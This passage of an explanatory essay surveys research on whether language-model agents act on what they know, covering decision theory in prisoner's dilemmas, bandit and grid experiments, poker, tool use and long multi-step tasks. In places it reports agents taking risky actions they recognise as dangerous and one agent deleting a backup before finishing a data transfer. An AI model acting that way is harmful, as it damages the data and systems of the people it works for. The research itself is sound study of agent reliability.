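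Models may have learned such answers from online discussions, so their choices in games are better evidence. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, with ten samples per setting. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. In their reasoning traces, they mostly tried to raise their own score, and often treated the similarity figure as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as causal decision theory recommends.

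Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior is hard to reconcile with any of the three theories. It cooperated in 70% of samples at a similarity of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further. For an agent that wants points, greater similarity can only strengthen the case for cooperating under evidential and functional decision theory, and it makes no difference under causal decision theory. Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise.

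Training can change which theory a model favours. The Kimi study trained Kimi K2.6 on dilemmas in which mutual cooperation earned 1 point each, mutual defection earned 0, and a lone defector gained 2 while the cooperator lost 1. It generated 16 attempts at each problem, scored each attempt against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator averages about −0.07 points and each defector about 1.07. The procedure therefore rewards defection, even though a group that always cooperates earns more than one that always defects.

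After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct one. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and two changed from causal to evidential. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

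## Knowing the best action and choosing another

A person may judge that it would be better to go to bed and then stay up anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes such a person as acting freely and intentionally against their own judgment about which option is better overall. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. A weak-willed agent has understood its situation and ranked its options, and goes wrong only when it acts.

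In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that this can happen. He holds that nobody who knows, or even believes, that they could do something better will continue with what they are doing. The person who stays up must therefore think, at least at that moment, that staying up is better. Newell's principle of rationality, applied strictly, implies the same about machines.

In 1970 the philosopher Donald Davidson set out the puzzle as three claims, each plausible, that seem to contradict one another:

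- An agent that wants to do A more than B, and believes it is free to do either, will do A if it intentionally does either.
- An agent that judges A better than B wants to do A more than B.
- Some agents intentionally do B while judging A better.

Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. An all-things-considered judgment is conditional, of the form "given all these reasons, A is better", while an all-out judgment is unconditional, of the form "B is better". The claims that link judging, wanting and acting concern all-out judgments, but weak-willed agents act against their all-things-considered judgments. The person who stays up accepts that the reasons taken together favour bed, but judges outright that staying up is better and acts on that judgment. This is irrational because it violates a principle of acting on all one's reasons, but it isn't a contradiction.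 Tenenbaum recounts in a survey of the subject that many philosophers doubt the weak-willed agent makes the second judgment at all, and that some think an agent can act even against its all-out judgment.

### What a machine would need

*Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) starts with the example of a man who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out and earnestly desires not to, but does it anyway. To be weak-willed in the same way, a machine would need counterparts to his knowledge and his desire. Two conflicting outputs are not enough, since we would not call a car weak-willed because its navigation system recommends turning left and the driver turns right.

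*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses the related case of an agent that holds a belief while judging that its evidence doesn't support it. A language model might report that a function can be exploited and then, when asked about its evidence, reply that its analysis doesn't justify that conclusion. The paper argues that this alone is no reason to call the model akratic, since it may just have responded to two different prompts. A model that drops a correct answer when a user objects isn't akratic, because it has given up the belief.

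An agent made up of several processes can still be weak-willed. *Weakness of Will* (Haas, 2014) attributes the human case to poor interaction between decision systems in the brain. The term therefore applies to a machine only if the better judgment belongs to the agent that acts. The agent must still hold that judgment when it acts, such judgments must normally guide its choices, and it must have been able to act on this one.

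Most experiments on language models test for something weaker, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap, where the agent has or states the knowledge that identifies the best action but takes another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports examples from several fields. Models can predict that players in a coordination game will do well by taking turns, yet fail to take turns themselves. They can also agree with moral frameworks on a questionnaire, then behave destructively when acting as agents with conflicting goals.

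### A model that writes "infinite" and picks something else

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a bandit task, named after slot machines. The agent faces several coloured buttons, each with its own fixed average reward, and has 50 presses in which to collect as much as possible. The averages are hidden, so the agent is not fully informed. It can, however, follow a standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

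score(a) = average reward from a so far + α · √( log t / n(a) ).

Here t is the number of steps so far, n(a) is the number of times the agent has pressed a, and α sets the size of the bonus for rarely pressed buttons. An untried button has n(a) = 0 and counts as having an infinite score, so the agent tries every button before repeating any. The scores determine which button the rule selects, even though the agent can't know which button is best.

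The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024, to write down the rule, compute the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest computed score also had the highest true score, even if some of the arithmetic was wrong. The figures in the table are percentages of all decisions over 64 sets of buttons.

| Reasoning | Pressed the highest-scoring button | Pressed the best button already tried | Pressed another |
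|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

The reasoning was correct about 90% of the time by these figures, though the paper's text gives 87%. When the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the matching button only 24% of the time. In 64% of cases it was greedy, choosing the best button among those it had already tried.

A choice counted as greedy only if another button had a higher score, and that button must have been an untried one, with an infinite score. The model could therefore avoid these errors without difficult arithmetic, by recognizing that infinity is larger than any other score. The researchers tried stronger wording, including the hint that infinite scores are strictly better, but the model behaved much the same.

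In the paper's printed example, the model had tried only the blue and green buttons. It gave blue a score of about 1.17, green about 1.47 and the rest infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. It added that the untried buttons had high priority but that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try". At least in this example, the model erred in drawing its conclusion from the scores, and then acted consistently with that conclusion.

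Departing from the rule didn't always reduce the reward. With 20 buttons, UCB uses 20 of its 50 presses to try each button once, and the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 lost less reward than UCB in such a short run. The experiment measures whether the model followed the rule it was told to follow, not whether it collected the most reward.

### Greediness, repetition and further training

Greediness was again the main failure when the researchers let the models play without prescribing a rule. With ten buttons, the 9B and 27B models had tried only about 65% of them after 50 presses, and the 2B model had tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. Giving the 2B and 27B models 100 presses made no difference, because they had stopped exploring early.

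When the researchers filled the smallest model's history with up to 100 repetitions of one button, it also chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another had given higher rewards. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the best rewards so far.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. The model's preference for the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions, but remained strong when the history contained many. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button raised the share tried from about 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate UCB worked better still and brought its losses close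 to UCB's.

The paper describes reinforcement learning as narrowing the knowing-doing gap. But it compares computed scores with actions only for the 27B model, which did not receive this training. The evidence for the trained models is that they explored more and lost less, which could happen without a closer link between what they compute and what they do.

In tic-tac-toe, the rewards aren't hidden. The 2B model saw the whole board and a list of legal moves, and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training raised its average result against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75, and against a strong search program from −0.95 to 0, the same as drawing every game. Without the list of legal moves, the trained model averaged 0.45 against the random player. The researchers didn't score the model's reasoning in these games, so the improvement doesn't show whether the untrained model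 had known the better moves.

### Measuring the gap in a fully visible grid

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, again tested GPT-OSS-20B on the kind of fully visible grid, with a key and a locked door, that Arghal and colleagues had used. The grid was nine cells by nine, and the prompt also stated whether the agent had the key. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs and compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those they forced it to make straight from the prompt.

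The researchers needed estimates of the model's beliefs and values. They estimated beliefs with probes that read the agent's position, key and door from the activations and gave a probability to each possible state. They estimated values with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that make the agent's actual moves most probable, assuming that the agent usually moves towards states it values more.

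From these estimates they calculated two quantities:

belief-action gap = (expected value of the best single action under the belief) − (expected value of the action taken)

value of perfect state information = (expected value of choosing after learning the true state) − (expected value of the best single action under the belief).

The corridor from the first section illustrates both. Suppose the agent is in cell 2 and assigns a probability of 0.8 to not having the key. Moving left is worth 6 with or without the key. Moving right is worth 4 without the key and 8 with it, so its expected value is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8. If the agent moves right, the belief-action gap is 6 − 4.8 = 1.2. An agent that first learned whether it had the key would get an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, so the information is worth 6.4 − 6 = 0.4. The two quantities add up to 1.6, the expected regret of moving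 right. Of this, 1.2 comes from acting against the belief and 0.4 from being unsure of the state.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, although those beliefs had become vaguer. On states not seen in training, the probes' best guess at the agent's position was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The prompt always showed the true state, so the value of information rose because the decoded belief was vaguer, not because anything was hidden from the agent. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning, the gap between the model's moves and its estimated beliefs and values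 still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the model's beliefs about its situation more precise.

The inferred values are the weakest part of this measurement. In states held out from the fitting, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, where random guessing among four directions would average 25%. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately. The gap tends to shrink when values predict an agent's moves better, so some of its fall after reasoning may reflect a better fit. Inferring values from behaviour can also hide a consistent mistake. If the agent always walked into the same dead end, the inferred values would favour the dead end, and the gap there would be small.

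Another result suggests that the activations contain useful information that the model's choices don't reflect. In a separate grid with four rooms, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the agent's own moves and, separately, to the optimal moves. Using the activations, it predicted the agent's moves with 45.4% accuracy and the optimal moves with 96.0% accuracy.

### Changes of mind without a change in the facts

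The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and forced the model to choose. It typically settled on its final move about halfway through the reasoning, after changing its preference six times on average. When the reasoning text also clearly stated the final choice, the model had nearly always settled on it earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

For 46 decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions at each interruption: whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these shifts, all six answers were right both before and after. In another 89, at least one answer was wrong both before and after, so an existing error may have contributed, but no answer changed from right to wrong. The correctness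 of at least one answer changed in only the remaining six shifts.

These shifts don't establish that the model knew the best move and abandoned it. Someone can know which neighbouring cells are walls and still misjudge which route around them is shorter. The shifts also happened during the model's reasoning, and it could still recover before it acted.

Three other decisions come closer to the Socratic puzzle. In each, the model moved into a wall and, when asked, correctly answered that this direction was blocked. Seeing that such a move is wasted requires no planning. But these cases come from 13 decisions that the researchers chose mostly for their failures, and the researchers got the answers by running the model again. The model could identify the wall, but it may not have done so when it chose the move.

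### Which changes alter the action

Okcu and colleagues then tested what controls the model's choice. They took the prompt from one decision, which showed the grid, and attached part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of it they attached. It gave the move originally chosen for the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. The borrowed reasoning therefore influenced the choice more than the grid did.

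A single sentence could have the same effect. The researchers inserted a claim that a second look at the grid showed the model's second choice to be the correct move. The model always switched when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

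Editing this model's activations affected its moves much less than changing its written reasoning did. At the last 12 tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict well how decided the model was. But shifting the activations there in a direction associated with a certain move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random shift did. Replacing all the activations at those tokens produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. The researchers tried only certain layers and kinds of edit, so other edits might work better.

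### Poker: a bad conclusion, faithfully carried out

If actions follow the written reasoning so closely, we would expect most errors to arise before the agent states its decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker. Players can't see one another's cards, but each decision can be checked against a rule that compares the hand's chance of winning with the pot odds. The pot odds are the amount a player must pay to stay in, divided by the pot after that payment. A player should fold if the chance of winning is lower than the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

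An earlier study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), reported that models often reason one way and act another. Wang found that the size of this gap depends heavily on how one reads the reasoning. When a program searched the text for phrases such as "should raise", Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself in 26.4% of decisions, but the program often picked up an option that the model had mentioned and rejected. When the model had to state its decision on a labelled line, the rate was 0.7%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate with the labelled line was 1.4%, although 38% of its replies lacked a usable label.

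Wang also asked both models to write out their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds and the rule before deciding. The table breaks down the decisions that went against the rule.

| Cause of error (% of classifiable errors) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate of the chance of winning | 37.8 | 51.5 |
| Misapplied the rule | 33.4 | 8.4 |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8 | 40.1 |

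In one case, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7% and copied out the rule, under which it should have raised, but it called because the hand had only "marginal strength". Of its 218 misapplications of the rule, 99.5% were too cautious. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would have erred in both directions. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

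Haiku may have had good reason to call, because the rule is crude and a middling hand may not be worth raising against several opponents. The prompt also supplied the rule, so copying it out doesn't show that Haiku accepted it as the best guide. If Haiku treated the weakness of the hand as a further reason, then in Davidson's terms it judged, all things considered, that it should call, and it acted on that judgment.

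*PokerSkill* (2026) traces some poker errors to an even earlier stage. It reports that leading models can explain ideas such as pot odds in isolation but fail to apply them. It also attributes an error by Claude Opus 4.6 to misreading the state of the game.

### Tools that models need and don't use

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, locate the failure later, between an internal signal and the action. They gave four small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without it. The models' tool use did not match their need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

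Using probes, the researchers could often tell from a model's activations whether it needed the tool. In the two models whose errors they traced in detail, the most common pattern was a correct probe reading followed by the wrong action. When they used the probe to force or block tool calls, Qwen3-8B's mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

Only some of these mismatches are bad choices. Most of Qwen3-8B's were calculator calls for sums it could do unaided. If a call carries no penalty, checking a sum is a precaution that adds no regret. Llama-3.2-3B is a better example of failure because, on 39% of all the arithmetic problems, it needed the calculator but answered without it.

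The probe also doesn't show that the models recognized their own limits. A probe that detected only the length of a sum would predict fairly well whether a tool was needed. The researchers could make models start or stop calling tools by editing the activations that predicted the call, but they had no comparable causal test for the activations that predicted need. When they asked the models whether a tool was necessary, the answers matched actual need poorly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question.

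### Risks recognized in general

Models can also fail to apply general knowledge to a particular case. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) first asked models general questions, such as whether a command that deletes every file on a computer is dangerous. The models passed more than 98% of these tests. Their performance fell by more than 23% when they had to spot the same kinds of risk in records of an agent's actions. When they acted as agents, they avoided the risky action in fewer than 26% of tests. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern.

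Aristotle explained some weakness of will in a similar way. A person may know that sweet things are unhealthy but not actively recognize, while eating something, that it is sweet. Tang and colleagues tested a remedy that fits this explanation. One component rewrote the agent's concrete steps as an abstract description, and another checked the description for risks. The system cut risky actions by 55.3%. But many failures may have a different cause, because the models did far worse at avoiding risks than at spotting them. An agent told to complete a task may recognize a danger and still put the task first, which would be a conflict of goals.

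### Whether the agent knew

A Socratic could reply to all these findings that the agent never knew which action was best, so it didn't act against its knowledge. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* cites four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for treating an internal representation as something like a belief. The representation should be accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, and work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it.

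The last criterion allows for a knowing-doing gap if it asks whether the agent normally uses representations of that kind. If it asked about the current choice alone, it would seem to rule out the gap by definition, since an agent that acts against a representation isn't using it. If a person usually goes to bed when they judge it best but stays up tonight, we needn't conclude that they have no such judgments.

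Even on this milder reading, a successful probe is weak evidence. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B in repeated games. The prompt gave the payoffs, which avoids the problem of inferred values, but not the opponent's strategy. The researchers decoded an estimate of that strategy from each model's activations. The best response to the estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. But a simple predictor given only the past moves estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. The decoded "belief" may therefore be little more than a record of those moves, rather than a conclusion drawn from them. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief, play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would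 give 50%, so the decoded information did have some effect on play. Sobotka and colleagues caution that these need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense.

Written reasoning passes the test of use more convincingly, at least when it ends in a clear decision. In Wang's games, the models' actions nearly always matched the decisions they had just written, and in the grid, changing the text changed the move. If the stated decision is the agent's judgment about what to do, these models act on their judgment much as Socrates claimed everyone does. Their mistakes mostly occur earlier, in the reasoning, as when a model writes that one button's score is infinite and then names another button as the highest.

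That is a failure of reasoning, and calling it weakness of will would not help explain it. To demonstrate weakness of will convincingly, an experimenter would have to show that, within a single run, the model judged one action best overall and then took another without revising its judgment. The experimenter would also have to show that changing such judgments normally changes what the model does. The few contradictions left in Wang's data may be examples, but some may just be slips in writing out the answer.

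## Carrying out a known plan over many steps

An agent can know the best plan, try to follow it and still make a mistake. In the corridor, the best plan is to move left once and then right three times, but an agent following it could lose count and stop in cell 3. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Someone booking a flight might plan to check each option's times and baggage allowance, apply any discounts and then compare prices. Leaving the discounts out of the plan would be a planning error, and miscopying a price would be an execution error.

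### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. To find the number of steps H that it completes with probability s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms, which gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), or

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps (ln(0.5) / ln(0.99)). At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps.

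| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. On a single-step test, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is only a small gain, so Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests can make progress look slower than it is. But the last column shows that if only one failure in a hundred is acceptable, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time can take on only ten steps.

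### A running sum

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

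All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. By the formula, that implies an accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers. The errors came from keeping a running total while doing both. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when their accuracy on the first turn was about the same.

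### What an earlier mistake does to later steps

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the formula's assumption of a constant error rate does not hold. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so they did not count old errors again. They considered whether accuracy fell because a long record is harder to use or because the model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, which they call self-conditioning.

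To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect with an error-free history but also got worse when it contained errors. One explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

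Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at tasks rather than just continue the text. Removing the reasoning from earlier turns may also have helped.

An earlier error can also ruin a task without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a series of records without reasoning and number each one. Partway through, Serval added 10 to a number the model had just written. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, so it added 1 correctly at each later step but every number it wrote was wrong. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps.

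The count had no errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs.

### Reasoning before answering

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With reasoning, the maximum was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. Its raw error rate may have been higher, since a reasoning model can correct a mistake before it answers.

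A model can in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to parallelize. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two matrices, but reasoning again helped substantially.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) chose a task in which each step depends on the one before. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a procedure that scrambles a message into a 128-bit code over 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. With one hosting provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, although some of these were development runs that the researchers aborted.

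The errors were not independent. Seven of the longer runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and no successful run did. Success also fell sharply when the model's earlier reasoning was missing from its context, whereas removing old reasoning may have protected Qwen3 from its past mistakes on the running-sum task.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about execution uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could list every move. The models solved small puzzles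 but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to almost zero. The paper concluded that the models' problem-solving does not generalize beyond a certain complexity.

Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as evidence that the models also struggle to carry out prescribed steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that execution was the main problem, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they failed.

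Errors compounding at a constant rate could produce a sudden collapse of this kind, but the error rate was not constant. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate would roughly square the probability of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would succeed about 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time at the next five. A constant rate would not make the first error come earlier in a longer puzzle, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

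Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that many of the failures came from limits on output length. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. But by Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks would fit within the 64,000-token limit, so the limit itself can't explain failures at eight. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50 moves. A model that stops early to save space would leave its list unfinished rather than make a wrong move.

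Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, though they made only ten attempts per puzzle size.

In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under restrictions on who may be together. Lawsen was right that this has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that the original study had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them and pointed out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs need only 11 crossings. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four but had trouble with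 five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

The test with the supplied algorithm also isolates execution less well than the running sum does. The Hanoi algorithm repeatedly calls itself, so the model has to remember which calls are unfinished. In a second puzzle, where two sets of checkers swap sides, the supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so a model following it would still have had to explore dead ends.

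### Where longer agent tasks break

Outside such experiments, agents usually have to make the plan as well as follow it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON to find where agents fail on longer tasks of this kind. They took short tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, then lengthened them by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions an optimal agent would need, so an agent's detours did not add to it.

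GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, did well on the short versions of the tasks, but their success rates fell sharply as the tasks got longer. The drop came after very small extensions on websites, and later with operating systems and databases. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and finally 7.4%, while Claude's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. A model with a 92.6% success rate would complete two independent tasks 86% of the time, so simple compounding probably can't explain GPT-5-mini's first drop. In the robot arm test, however, the model wrote the whole plan in advance and the simulator carried it out, so its failures are better evidence about planning than about execution.

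The researchers used a language model to sort the failed runs into seven categories. Planning errors were prominent. For example, one agent deleted a backup before it had finished transferring the data. Another category was forgetting. One shopping agent filtered for new products but later put a refurbished one in the cart, although the original requirement was still in its context. The exact shares are uncertain because the two human experts who labelled a sample of 40 runs often disagreed. *LEAD* (2026), which studied long puzzles with simple steps, attributes such failures more to execution than to planning. The tasks may explain the difference, since puzzles with simple steps require less planning.

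### Task lengths in late 2026

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This resembles H at s = 0.5, but also reflects planning and skill. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours.

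The recent figures are imprecise because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge these models. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

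Some earlier limits clearly no longer hold. A programming task that takes an expert 12 hours involves far more than 15 dependent steps, and GPT-5 had already passed 2,000 steps on the running sum. The failures at eight disks came from models of early 2025 and are weak evidence of what later models can do.

High reliability is harder to reach. If the risk of failure were constant per hour of human work, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on messy real work are much shorter than benchmarks imply. Real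 work also requires planning and judgment, so neither result shows how much of the shortfall comes from slips in execution.

### Whether a slip is irrational

Someone who misreads a 1 as a 7 while adding a column of figures gets the wrong total, but we wouldn't usually call them irrational. Unlike a weak-willed person, they didn't act against their judgment about what to do. The slip still adds to their regret, which compares actions regardless of their cause. But an agent that slips can still be boundedly optimal, because even the best program for its machine may sometimes slip.

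A slip is harder to tell from a bad decision in a language model, because the same process produces both its sums and its choices. The pattern of errors can help distinguish them. An occasional wrong digit looks like a slip, while skipping the same eight rounds run after run suggests the model has the procedure wrong.

An agent that knows how often it makes errors should take this into account when it chooses a plan. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, its chance of completing a 1,000-step task without error is about 37%. If it checks every step and immediately repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.01% per step and its chance of success rises to about 90%. When the task is worth much more than the effort of checking, skipping the checks is a bad choice by the agent's own goals, even if it makes no errors.

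The calculation assumes the agent is good at finding its own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that agents running on Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of their wrong steps. Immediately correcting that share of errors would lengthen the horizon by less than a quarter. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their totals on every turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first, then filled their context with the extra text. Qwen3 models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

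Taking a vote among several attempts helps if their errors are independent. If three attempts are each right 99% of the time, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. When Pai and Xian replaced their tools with a second copy of the model, voting corrected many of the arithmetic errors. Voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B with the running sum. Showing that model only its most recent turns worked better, because this hid most of its old mistakes and the last total contained everything it needed from earlier turns. An agent can also save its progress. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised success rates by letting agents return to an earlier checkpoint, with their context and environment restored, and try again using what they had learned.

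For a repetitive task, an agent can often do better by writing a program than by listing every step. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a function that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. The model only has to get the program right once, and the computer then repeats the steps reliably.

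Shojaee and colleagues object that solutions to such puzzles probably appear in the models' training data, so a correct program is weak evidence that a model can reason through the steps itself. That is a fair objection to using the program as a test of execution, but writing the program is still the better plan for an agent whose goal is to move the disks. The models in the original study could not do this because they were told to list every move.

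## What a bad choice shows about a machine's competence

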